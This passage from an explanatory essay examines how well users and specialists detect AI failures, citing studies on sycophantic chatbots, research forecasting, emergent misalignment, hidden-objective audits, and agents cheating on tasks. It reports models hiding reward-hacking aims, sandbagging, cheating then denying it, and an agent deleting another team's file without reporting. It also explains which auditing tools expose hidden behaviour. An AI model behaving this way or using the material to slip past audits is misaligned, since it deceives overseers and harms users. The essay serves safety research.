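Only 22% of the most fluent users' failures were wholly invisible, compared with 86% of the least fluent users'. But skilled users still miss things fairly often. An invisible failure occurred in 26% of the most fluent users' conversations (the sum of the last two rows), slightly more than the figure of about 21% for the least fluent.

#### Is the result circular?

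The link between fluency and visible failure comes partly from how conversations are labeled. Questioning the model's output and asking for changes count as signs of fluency, and passively accepting an answer is the strongest sign that a user lacks it. A user's objection is also one of the main things that make a failure visible, so a single message saying "That's wrong, try again" can both raise a conversation's fluency rating and change its failure from invisible to visible.

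Each rating also describes a conversation rather than the person in it. An expert who only asks for a synonym has shown no fluent behaviour and may well receive the lowest rating.

Potts and Sudhof used a statistical model to adjust for the length of the conversation, the difficulty of the task and the number of fluent behaviours. Each step up the fluency scale still doubled the odds that a failure was visible. But these adjustments can't remove the overlap, because the same objection still contributes to both labels. Researchers could test this better by rating each user's fluency in one conversation and looking for failures in another. Better still, they could teach a randomly chosen group of users to question answers and have independent experts check the results.

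#### Harder tasks, more failures

Fluent users also meet more failures, the other half of the paradox, because they attempt harder tasks. On a five-point scale of difficulty, the most fluent conversations averaged 3.1 and the least fluent 1.5. In the statistical model, each extra point of difficulty cut the odds of a conversation without failures by about 40%.

After controlling for difficulty and length, Potts and Sudhof found that more fluent users were slightly more successful. Each step up the fluency scale was associated with about 12% higher odds of a conversation without failures. If fluency causes the difference, making the least fluent users as fluent as the most fluent would raise their success rate on the same tasks from 76% to roughly 82%.

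That assumption is shaky because a user who objects to a bad answer makes the conversation longer, so length is partly a result of failures and how the user reacts to them. Adjusting for length could therefore overstate or understate how useful fluency is. The language model that rated difficulty also read the whole transcript, so it may have rated a task as harder because the conversation went badly. The data are consistent with skilled users getting more out of AI, but also with skilled users mainly choosing harder tasks and complaining more.

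#### An experiment with a flattering chatbot

An experiment can avoid the circularity by measuring failure separately from what users say. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students with a basic knowledge of machine learning to find the faults in two programs, each containing four deliberate errors. Each student had help from two chatbots, one designed to agree with the student's mistaken ideas and the other to correct them. The two were meant to behave alike when a student had no mistaken ideas.

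With the agreeable chatbot, students corrected fewer of their misconceptions, spent more time on useless advice and did significantly worse at improving the programs. Yet they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference. The researchers had planted the errors themselves, so they could measure the harm without relying on complaints. All the students were novices, so the experiment doesn't show whether an experienced programmer would have noticed the chatbot agreeing with a bad idea.

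## Specialists predicting, grading and auditing AI systems

The students who failed to notice the flattering chatbot were new to machine learning. Specialists who build and test AI systems know far more about how training works and have watched many models go wrong, so one would expect them to judge models better. They also predict the results of experiments, grade model outputs and investigate models for undisclosed behaviour, and much of this work leaves records that researchers can score.

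### Guessing which research idea will work

Many promising AI research ideas fail, and often researchers can find out only by running an experiment that takes weeks. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether anyone can predict which of two competing ideas will work better. They took pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two methods of getting a model to ignore its safety training, and removed the results. They counted an idea as better if it had scored higher on most of the benchmarks, or standard tests, in the original paper.

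The human part of the study involved 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Five researchers judged the pairs on each of five topics, which included reasoning, AI agents and alignment. Of the 25, 68% had published on the topic they judged, and the others had read widely about it. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each pair.

| Judge | Correct out of 45 pairs | Accuracy |
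|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards | 27 | 60.0% |
| Trained language model | 29 | 64.4% |

Tossing a coin would give 50%. The experts did not agree with each other much either. Each expert sided with the majority 75.1% of the time on average, which Wen and colleagues compare with the agreement among reviewers at a major AI conference. But each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so five people tossing coins would side with their majority about 69% of the time. Voting had worked very well for the readers who spotted AI-written articles because each of them knew something, but these experts had little knowledge to pool.

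The sample is small, at 45 pairs. A panel with a true accuracy of 60% would get 22 or fewer right about one time in twelve, and the model beat the experts by only seven pairs. Wen and colleagues also describe these pairs as a challenging subset. The model scored 77% on the full set of 1,585, so the experts might have done better on a more typical selection.

#### Were there any cues to learn?

The model's score on the full set helps explain why the experts did badly. Kahneman and Klein's first condition for skilled intuition is that valid cues exist, and a statistical model that predicts the outcomes is good evidence that they do. The research outcomes were apparently predictable, though the political events that Tetlock's forecasters faced may not have been. The researchers probably lacked the second condition, a chance to learn the cues. A researcher finishes a few projects a year, waits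 a long time for each result, and mostly reads papers in which the new method wins. By contrast, Wen and colleagues had trained their model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on 6,000 earlier pairs with known winners.

The experts also followed at least one misleading cue, often choosing the more mathematically complex idea even when it was the worse one. Readers who took any fancy word as a sign of AI made the same kind of mistake.

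A model can find false cues too. For example, authors seldom publish a new method that does worse than the old ones, so a model could do well by choosing whichever idea sounded newer. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that the model was about as accurate when the older idea had done better. They also tested it on 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, and it got 21 right. This test is fairer because publication had not filtered those ideas, but random guessing would get at least 21 right about 8% of the time.

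GPT-4.1 scored 77% when Wen and colleagues trained it on the bare outcomes, but about 48% when they trained it to write out its reasoning first. The skill therefore seems to come from examples rather than explanations, which fits the pattern view. However, GPT-4.1 wrote the explanations itself, before it could do the task, so they may have been bad.

#### The 2026 follow-up

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (May 2026) got a similar result from a much smaller model in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their scores on a benchmark. After training on most of these pairs, a model with 8 billion parameters judged 77.1% of the test pairs correctly. GPT-5, without special training for the task, judged 61.1% correctly.

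To get these percentages, Mule and colleagues asked each model about every pair twice, with the order of the ideas reversed, and gave credit only if it chose the better idea both times. Random guessing would therefore score 25%. Wen and colleagues had applied the same rule to their models but not to the human experts, so their comparison was, if anything, unfair to the model. Their statement that untrained models did no better than guessing also needs qualifying. GPT-4.1 scored about 52% before training, twice the rate for random guessing, although a model that always chose the longer idea might score about 50%.

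The small model's skill was narrow. On 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, it scored 45.7%, almost the same as GPT-5's 46.0%. In the main test, the ideas came from the same leaderboards and years as the training ideas, so the model could learn what tends to win on a particular benchmark. The students who learned to name owls also lost much of their advantage with unfamiliar species.

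Mule and colleagues did not test any people. Wen's experts gave a choice and a reason but no probability, so their answers can't show whether they realized how little they knew.

### A result that surprised the specialists

In *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't warn the user. The model then wrote insecure code, as they expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. In some of them it argued that AI should enslave humans. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of these questions were malicious. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a good reason, such as a computer security class.

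Later work often mentions that experts had not expected emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, refers to a pre-publication survey showing that the result was highly unexpected. The team that discovered the effect ran the survey themselves. Owain Evans, who led the project, described it on X when announcing their paper. The team had shown researchers a long list of possible experimental results, which mixed the real ones with other plausible ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real ones highly surprising.

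It was useful to survey specialists in advance, because almost any result seems obvious to some people once they know it. The survey is decent evidence that specialists' mental models of training were incomplete. They knew that a model learns from its training examples, but did not expect training on insecure code to make it malicious in general.

But it does not show that they were badly calibrated. Suppose a perfectly calibrated researcher considers 200 possible results and gives each a 5% chance. About ten will turn out to be true. Those ten will make exciting papers, and the other 190 may never be published. Anyone who read only the published papers would conclude that the researcher was wrong every time.

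Measuring calibration would require collecting probabilities for a whole set of experiments, running all of them and counting every result, dull or exciting. Evans's team asked for ratings of surprise instead of probabilities, and "very surprising" could mean a 10% chance to one person and 0.1% to another. The other items on the list were there for comparison, so there is no complete set of outcomes to score.

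### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

Predictions about one's own work should be easier. In 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers. They supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. When the programmers used AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and versions of Claude that are now old.

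Before they started, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased their time by 19%. For a task that would take an hour without AI, these percentages correspond to a forecast of 46 minutes, a later estimate of 48 and an actual time of 71.

METR also asked outsiders for forecasts. Experts in machine learning predicted a time saving of 38% and economists predicted 39%. Even the people who knew a lot about AI were therefore further off than the programmers, although the outsiders could not watch the work.

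The programmers knew these projects extremely well, and they got quick, clear feedback when a program crashed. But they never did the same task both with and without AI, so they couldn't learn from their daily work how long a task would have taken the other way. Kahneman and Klein use the term fractionated expertise for cases like this, where someone judges code well but is poor at estimating how quickly it was written. Waiting for a model to write code may also feel less tiring than typing it, and people could easily mistake less effort for less time.

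METR began a second trial later in 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now seemed to finish about 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% faster, though the uncertainty ranges for both estimates included no effect. METR did not trust either estimate because between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so the real saving was probably larger.

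The slowdown finding therefore applies to the tools of early 2025. Whether programmers still misjudge their speed is a separate question, and it is getting harder to answer because fewer of them are willing to work without AI for comparison.

### Grading a model's work by hand

Graders have an easier job than forecasters because the work is already in front of them. Most AI benchmarks avoid human graders by using questions whose answers a computer can check, but much professional work has no such answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore gave models some of its own work and graded the results by the standards it sets for its employees.

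In a first round published in October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders checked each piece of work against a rubric listing what a good version should contain or do. The two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would hand over a task only if a model met 100% of them. It had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try.

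A month later, Epoch tested newer versions. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Yet the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines results from many benchmarks, so someone choosing between them by the index would have no reason to expect this gap.

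#### What the graders may have noticed

One of the mistakes from October shows why hand grading can catch errors that an automatic check would miss. GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models, and it set the limit on the length of their answers so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then reported these failures as an important discovery about the models' abilities. The report could look sound to a reader who did not know what such experiments normally produce, but a grader who has run a few of them would probably suspect the set-up on seeing the 22%.

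Another task was to make a graphic in Epoch's usual style, with many examples provided. Fable 5.1 put far too much in its chart, while a human designer made a clean, simple one. Hong and colleagues found that the models were generally worse at picking up patterns from examples than at clearly defined tasks such as data analysis. A rubric can require that a chart not be cluttered, but the grader still has to be able to recognize clutter, much as a firefighter has to be able to recognize a spongy roof by feel.

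The 17-point gap alone does not prove that the graders saw something real that the benchmarks missed. In the October round, Epoch averaged the scores over five categories of work. In such an average, a lead of about 43 points in two categories and a tie in the other three would produce the whole gap. One model may also have suited the graders' tastes better. Agreement between graders who did not know which model they were marking would be stronger evidence than the size of the gap.

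Models are not yet an obvious substitute for these graders. Hong found that they preferred their own output to human work that was better.

### When the answer key is wrong

Checking answers against a key seems to need much less expertise, provided the key is right. Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, tested AI agents on unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. The problems were well defined, so they left no room for taste, and a typical one would take a leading expert up to a day. Physicists had worked out the solutions beforehand, and a program marked only the final answers.

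GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 answers right. The first count was lower because the physicists' own solutions contained errors, which the model had found, and several of its correct answers were marked wrong as a result.

Errors in an answer key matter more as a model gets better, because they make up a larger share of its apparent mistakes. Suppose a key has 40 errors in 1,000 problems, and the model's wrong answers never match the key's. A weak model gets 400 problems wrong. It also gets about 24 of the 40 problems with faulty key answers right, and those are marked wrong too, so about 6% of its 424 apparent mistakes are really the key's. A strong model gets only 20 problems wrong, but about 39 of its correct answers are marked wrong, so about two-thirds of its 59 apparent mistakes are the key's.

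A grader who has learned from years of weaker models that a mismatch means a wrong answer would usually be mistaken with the strong model. The grader could not tell from the page of calculations that the base rate had changed.

Grading only the final answer can also credit a model that reached a correct result through faulty reasoning. Chandra and colleagues contrast their method with First Proof, a mathematics challenge in which people read and assess the whole proof. This takes far more expert time, but it gives the grader a chance to find out who made a mistake.

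### Does experience protect against wrong advice?

Some of the best evidence on how specialists respond to an AI's mistakes comes from radiology, because researchers can plant the mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists rated each image on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The suggested category was correct for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

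| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the advice was right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases might conclude that experience no longer mattered. But when the advice was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, though even they made mistakes more than half the time on the kind of image they had read for years.

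The top group had five members, so its 45.5% is a rough figure. An answer counted as correct only if the radiologist chose the exact category, so some errors may have made little difference to a patient. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have encouraged trust, though a real system that is usually right would do the same.

A newer study, published in 2024 by Feiyang Yu and colleagues, gives less reason to rely on experience. In it, 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without help from an AI. Neither years of experience, nor specialising in the chest, nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicted who would benefit. This is a different question from Dratsch's, because the benefit depends on good advice as well as bad. But the result gives hospitals little reason to choose users by their years of service. The AI's wrong predictions made the radiologists' own readings worse.

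In another 2024 experiment, *Care to Explain?*, Drew Prinster and colleagues gave X-ray cases with AI advice to 220 physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists. About nine in ten of their diagnoses were right when the advice was right, but only about one in four were when it was wrong. Some of the physicians saw a marked area on the image that supposedly explained the advice. This raised their accuracy when the advice was right, but not when it was wrong.

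Radiologists can see signs of cancer in half a second, so an inability to spot abnormalities can't fully explain why they follow an AI system's wrong suggestions. Perhaps the suggestion changes what they look for, just as searching for nodules led radiologists to miss the image of a gorilla in a lung scan. Or they may see the right signs but distrust their own reading because the system has usually been right. Accuracy scores can't distinguish this failure of confidence from a failure of perception, but records of the radiologists' eye movements might help.

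### Searching for a hidden objective

A model audit is an investigation into what a trained model does or aims at. The investigators may not know what they are looking for, whereas a radiologist knows roughly what cancer looks like. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Samuel Marks and colleagues, 2025) turned this problem into a game with a known answer.

Part of the Anthropic team first trained a model to have a secret aim. Developers often train language models using a reward model, a second program that scores answers roughly as people would. Reward models have biases. Marks and colleagues invented some, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained their model on documents that described them. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited biases that were described in the documents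 but that it had not been trained to exploit. This suggested that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models by exploiting whatever biases they had, not just a set of separate habits.

Four teams of researchers then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. They knew it might have a worrying objective but not what the objective was. Three teams succeeded, all of which had access to the model's internal workings and training data. The fourth could only talk to the model.

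The training data seems to have been especially valuable because it contained the documents about biases. One team found them by starting with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into features that people can often interpret. Others noticed strange behaviour and searched the data for an explanation. A researcher who saw an odd recipe could form a hunch and then check it. The fire commanders checked their hunches in their imagination, but the team that could only talk to the model could hardly check theirs at all.

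Only one team lost, so the game can't show whether it lost for lack of the data, access to the internal workings, luck or skill. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) mentions a second game with a similar result. Investigators had to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests, and access to the models' answers alone was not enough.

Many people outside an AI company, like the losing team, can talk to a model but can't see its data. Reading a model's reasoning text is also an attempt to judge it from what it writes, and people did little better than chance at it.

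### Fifty-six models and an artificial investigator

An auditing game with human players is hard to repeat because players who know the answer can't play again. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human players with an AI agent and built many more models for it to investigate.

The researchers began with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, secretly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, and giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. They taught each behaviour to some models through conversations that demonstrated it and to others through 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of behaviour and training methods.

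The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It talked to each model for a while and then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if another language model judged that any of the ten was right. The agent always had an ordinary chat with the model, and in most conditions one extra tool. These are the average success rates over all 56 models:

| What the agent had | Success rate |
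|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that makes the model more inclined to be honest | 22.3% |
| Chat and text completion, with prompts by a second AI | 58.0% |
| Chat and user sampling, with prompts by a second AI | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with prompts by a second AI | 51.6% |

The three successful tools all get a model to write something other than a normal reply. In text completion, it continues a passage outside any conversation. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the investigator supplies the first words of the model's answer and the model continues it.

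User sampling, which has a model write the user's side of a conversation, exposed the model that was lenient toward Anthropic. The model produced users who said they worked there, which led the agent to pretend to work at different companies and compare the feedback. With user sampling, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, but it rarely did so without the tool.

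#### Good evidence that did not help

When the agent had to write the prompts itself, it did no better with any of the three techniques than with chat alone, succeeding between 34.5% and 35.0% of the time. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool produces good evidence when tested alone but doesn't lead an investigator to the answer. They found several reasons for this gap.

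In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. When it had prefilling, it often supplied words that the model would probably have said anyway, which revealed nothing new.

Some tools misled the agent. Models that the researchers had pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. With the summaries from Petri, it questioned the model about a third as often as without them. In half of the runs in which it read the summaries, it used its questions to test ideas from them. It found the models' habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 41 of 64 attempts with the summaries and 17 of 64 without. But it found a concern for animal welfare in only 37 attempts with the summaries, compared with 60 without.

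In other cases, the agent had the evidence but failed to understand it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder showed that the model's internal activity was related to the format of programming contests. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested for cheating. Another model became more excitable as a conversation went on. The summaries described this directly, but the agent took it for flattery.

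The agent's trouble resembles that of the physics novices, who circled much the same words as the graduate students but did not know what followed from them. Someone who knew that models sometimes cheat in this way would have had an obvious hypothesis to test. This supports the knowledge view, at least for auditing, because an auditor has to think of the right hypothesis before testing it. Sheshadri and colleagues similarly say that checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of it.

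The comparison with people is limited, because Haiku 4.5 was a weak investigator by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger model or an experienced human might use the same tools much better. Sheshadri and colleagues expect agents to need less help with prompts as they improve.

#### How much depends on the model under investigation

How the researchers trained a model mattered about as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest type of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents. It succeeded 22.2% of the time with the hardest type, which had learned its behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger of the two kinds of training against confession. With the hardest type, nine of the 12 extra tools made the agent's results worse, and none improved them by more than about two percentage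 points.

Text completion works best on models trained on documents, which makes sense because the tool has them produce more text of the same kind. An auditor who practised only on such models would see the tool succeed repeatedly and might reasonably come to trust it. The feedback would be quick, clear and correct, but it would not prepare the auditor for other models. Nobody knows which type a future model with an undisclosed aim would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that such a model might be harder to audit than any of theirs, because its bad behaviour could come from many parts of its training.

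The benchmark also measures hits much better than false alarms. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, and the agent loses no credit for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. An auditor who reported a planted behaviour in every model would always be right that one was there. Outside the benchmark, some models will have nothing to find, so an auditor's accusation is weak evidence until someone has counted how often that auditor accuses such models.

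## What skill at recognising model failures would require

The builders of an auditing game know what they planted, so they can tell the players afterwards who was right. Most people who look for faults in AI models never get such a clear answer, and few researchers have studied how these people work.

### How practitioners look for faults

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) found no research on how practitioners detect design faults in image-recognition models, so for *Faulty or Ready?* they interviewed 18 people who built machine learning systems for a living. Each participant imagined taking over an intern's model, which was meant to tell blind people whether they were in a kitchen, a bedroom or some other room. Participants saw the model's accuracy, a table of the rooms it confused, and sample pictures with its answers.

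The researchers had hidden several faults in this material. The intern had collected bright, professional pictures from the web, but users would take ordinary ones at home. Every living room in the training pictures had a television and no other room did, so the model might have learned to recognise televisions instead of living rooms.

Most participants started from the model's visible mistakes. Only two, both very experienced, worried about how changes such as darker pictures would affect the model. Three-quarters of those with moderate or high experience discussed searching for hidden faults only after the interviewers prompted them.

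Some of the experts did seem to have a trained eye. They looked at the general shape of a few saliency maps, which mark the parts of a picture that most influenced the model's answer, and judged whether the model had learned anything useful. One took very small marked areas as a sign of overfitting, where a model has memorised its training examples instead of learning what they have in common. This resembles a radiologist's first impression of a mammogram, but the interviews did not test whether the experts read the maps correctly.

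Only three participants tested their explanation of a fault before trying to fix it. One of them, suspecting that a model recognised kitchens by the colour white, would cover everything that wasn't white and check whether the model's confidence in its answer rose. The others mostly changed the model or its data and checked whether accuracy rose. This can improve a model without revealing what was wrong with it, so someone could do it for years and learn little about diagnosing faults.

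Better tools help only partly. In an earlier study, *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (2022), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues gave 18 practitioners an interactive tool that explained an image model's answers in several ways. An explanation might show, for example, that the model recognised a Gila woodpecker by the cactus it was standing on. Two-thirds of the practitioners managed to identify faults, but some people misread the explanations and blamed the wrong fault because it fitted what they already believed.

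#### Does experience help?

In *Black Magic in Deep Learning* (2020), Anand, Wang and colleagues measured the value of experience directly. They gave 31 people up to two hours to tune the same image model by choosing its hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training starts. Participants could watch the model's error during training and stop early if the error looked bad. Their months of experience correlated .60 with final accuracy.

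The study counted anyone with more than nine months' experience as an expert, so it is weak evidence about real mastery. Part of the advantage may also come from knowing something that could be taught in one sentence. Eleven of the 15 settings had sensible default values, which most people with some experience left alone at first, while novices began changing them immediately. Everyone who started with the defaults reached more than 50% accuracy, whereas 320 random combinations of settings averaged 42%. A note saying "leave the optional settings alone at first" might have closed much of the gap, as a page of instructions did for novice chick sexers, but Anand and colleagues did not test this.

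#### From pictures to transcripts

Those studies looked at models that label pictures. By 2026, many practitioners had to judge agents, which use a language model to carry out a task in many steps and leave a long record of what they did. Reading every record takes too long, so AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, had a language model read agents' reasoning and actions and label any cheating. Its researchers revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much it missed by testing it on cheats that people had found by hand. NIST, the US government's standards institute, also used an automated tool to search transcripts, and had people confirm each case of successful cheating it reported. Both organisations warn that their tools may still miss some cheating.

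People therefore still have to use their own judgment to find the examples that show whether a monitor works, and to decide whether it is right when it flags a failure.

### Learning judgment from slow feedback

Researchers often call good judgment about what to work on "research taste". Olah (2021), in *Research Taste Exercises*, argues that it is hard to develop because testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback a year. Olah suggests quicker ways to get feedback. A student can write down a list of ideas, ask a mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss the ones they disagree about. The student can also watch what happens when other people try an idea the student once had.

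Olah treats judgment as something people learn from many examples, but also calls theoretical knowledge "table stakes" for it. Someone who knows too little about a field can't make much use of feedback.

How useful the substitutes are depends on how accurate their answers are. In the study by Wen and colleagues, experts did no better than chance at choosing which of two research ideas would work. A student who learns to predict such a mentor's ratings may learn the mentor's mistakes. Christian Szegedy, one of the researchers Olah quotes, blames most of his research errors on listening to criticism from mentors he respected. Olah sees much truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, since people who ignored their mentors and failed are less likely to give advice. Watching other people's projects has a similar problem, because failed projects often go unpublished.

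Someone diagnosing a fault in a model usually gets faster and clearer feedback. A small model may take only an hour to retrain, and an agent's record may show exactly which file it changed. A learner who writes down a suspected cause and its probability before each check could test dozens of guesses in the time it takes to finish one research project.

### One diagnosis, step by step

Suppose a company trains a classifier to mark customers' messages as urgent or not urgent. The company tests it on 1,000 messages that one employee has labelled. A second employee labels the same messages independently and agrees with the first on 82% of them. The classifier agrees with the first employee on 97%.

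One practitioner in the interviews by Balayn and colleagues used agreement between people as a benchmark, and would not worry about a model that failed to beat it. Beating the benchmark does not necessarily mean that a model is relying on an illegitimate shortcut.

Suppose every message has a true answer and each of the two employees independently gets 10% wrong. They agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 81%) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 1%), which makes 82%. A perfect classifier would disagree with the first employee only when that employee was wrong, so it would score 90%. A score of 88% could therefore exceed human agreement without indicating a problem. Similarly, Goldberg's formulas beat the clinicians they were modelled on because they left out the clinicians' random slips. But a score of 97% is higher than even a perfect classifier should get.

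| Step | In this case | What the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | The classifier scores 97%, and people agree on 82% | Recognition, because someone who has seen many such scores may sense at once that this one is too good |
| Violated expectation | A perfect classifier should score about 90% | Stated knowledge of how errors in the labels limit a score |
| Causal hypothesis | Test messages leaked into the training data, so the classifier memorised their labels | Either a memory of a similar case or knowledge of how training works |
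| Check | Look for copies, then test the classifier on new messages | Stated knowledge of what each possible cause predicts |

An experienced practitioner might see the 97% and think of leakage within a second, much as a fire commander sees a scene and thinks of an action. That saves time, but the 97% could have other explanations. The calculation assumed that the first employee's mistakes were random. If the same employee also labelled the training data and always marked one client's messages as urgent, the classifier could have learned the habit and reproduced the mistakes.

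How the company made the labels also matters. If each label were a majority vote of three such employees, about 97% of the labels would be right, so a perfect classifier would score about 97%. The practitioner would see the same two numbers on the screen, but the instant suspicion would be wrong.

To check for leakage, someone searches the training data for the test messages and finds 800 of the 1,000. The classifier's 970 correct answers include all 800 of these but only 170 of the other 200, or 85%. The lower accuracy is also evidence against the idea that the classifier learned the employee's habits, because learning them should have helped just as much with messages it had never seen.

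The company should still remove the copies, retrain the classifier and have the first employee label some new messages to test it on. A simple search for copies can miss near-copies, such as two messages from one customer about the same broken machine, so even the 85% may be too high. The score on the new messages will show how well the classifier works.

Knowing the cause also helps with cases that look quite different. NIST uses the term "solution contamination" for when an agent solves a test task using information that the test was not meant to provide and that would not be available in real use. For example, the agent might find the answer online during the test, even if its training data contains no copied messages. Someone who had learned to spot leakage only as duplicate rows in a table would miss this, but understanding why duplicates are a problem could help them work it out.

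### Which failures people could learn to recognise

Kahneman and Klein argue that skilled intuition requires valid cues and a chance to learn them through feedback. AI systems make this learning harder, since a cue that works on one model may fail on the next.

| Failure | Are there valid cues? | Do they survive a new model? | Does the judge learn the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training faults | Often | Mostly | Yes, after a proper check |
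| Factual errors | Yes, for someone who knows the subject | Subject knowledge does, but cues from style may not | Only if someone looks it up |
| Agents cheating on tasks | Often, in the record of their actions | Some do | Sometimes, from logs or planted cheats |
| Concealed aims | Unknown | Unknown | Rarely, outside experiments |

Training faults are the best candidates for this kind of skill. If a model's error keeps falling on its training data but rises on data held back from training, it is probably overfitting. This pattern follows from what overfitting is, so it applies to new models as well as old ones. Practitioners can also get feedback quickly, provided they test the suspected cause instead of just trying fixes.

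The most dependable sign of a factual error is a conflict with something the judge already knows. A historian may catch a wrong date at once but miss a mistake about chemistry in the next paragraph. Regular users may also learn which topics a particular model handles badly, but a new release can make that knowledge out of date, just as a newer model misled one of the expert readers of AI-written articles. Users can often look up the correct answer easily, but they have no reason to if they see nothing wrong.

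#### Agents that cheat

Agents that cheat on tasks often leave clear evidence, and the record of what they did is a more useful source than asking them. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in an AISI test cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns in its reasoning about forbidden actions and then carried them out.

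A judge could quickly learn to look for remarks like that, but they may stop appearing. AISI warns that more capable models could find ways of cheating that are harder to detect. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes 25 incidents that involved both overreach and deception, and five in which the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in these incidents effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

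Judges can't recognise some cheating unless they know the situation. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Deleting a large file is a normal way to free up space, so a judge who didn't know the file was still in use would have no reason to suspect the deletion.

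Researchers can plant opportunities to cheat, then give judges reliable answers about whether a model took them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this with Terminal Bench, a well-known set of coding and other computer tasks. Its tasks contain shortcuts, and a program can detect when an agent takes one. Efroni created the test partly because both human inspection and AI judges can be unreliable. Planted shortcuts would also make good practice material, though they cover only the kinds of cheating that somebody has thought of.

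#### Concealed aims

Nobody knows whether cues learned from the planted aims in auditing games would work on real concealed aims. Outside such games, an auditor who finds nothing can't tell whether the model was harmless or the search was poor. An auditor could therefore spend ten years on this work and become very confident without becoming more accurate.

### How often a warning is right

Even a skilled judge can raise mostly false alarms if the failure is rare. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the security startup Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In late 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal reports that the rate for Grok 4.7 was 50.9%.

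Suppose a reviewer flags 90% of the runs in which an agent cheated and 5% of those in which it didn't. The table shows what happens if the reviewer reads 1,000 runs by each model.

| Model | Cheating runs flagged | Honest runs flagged | Share of flags that are right | Share of unflagged runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 7 of 8 | 50 of 992 | 13% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 72 of 80 | 46 of 920 | 61% | 0.9% |
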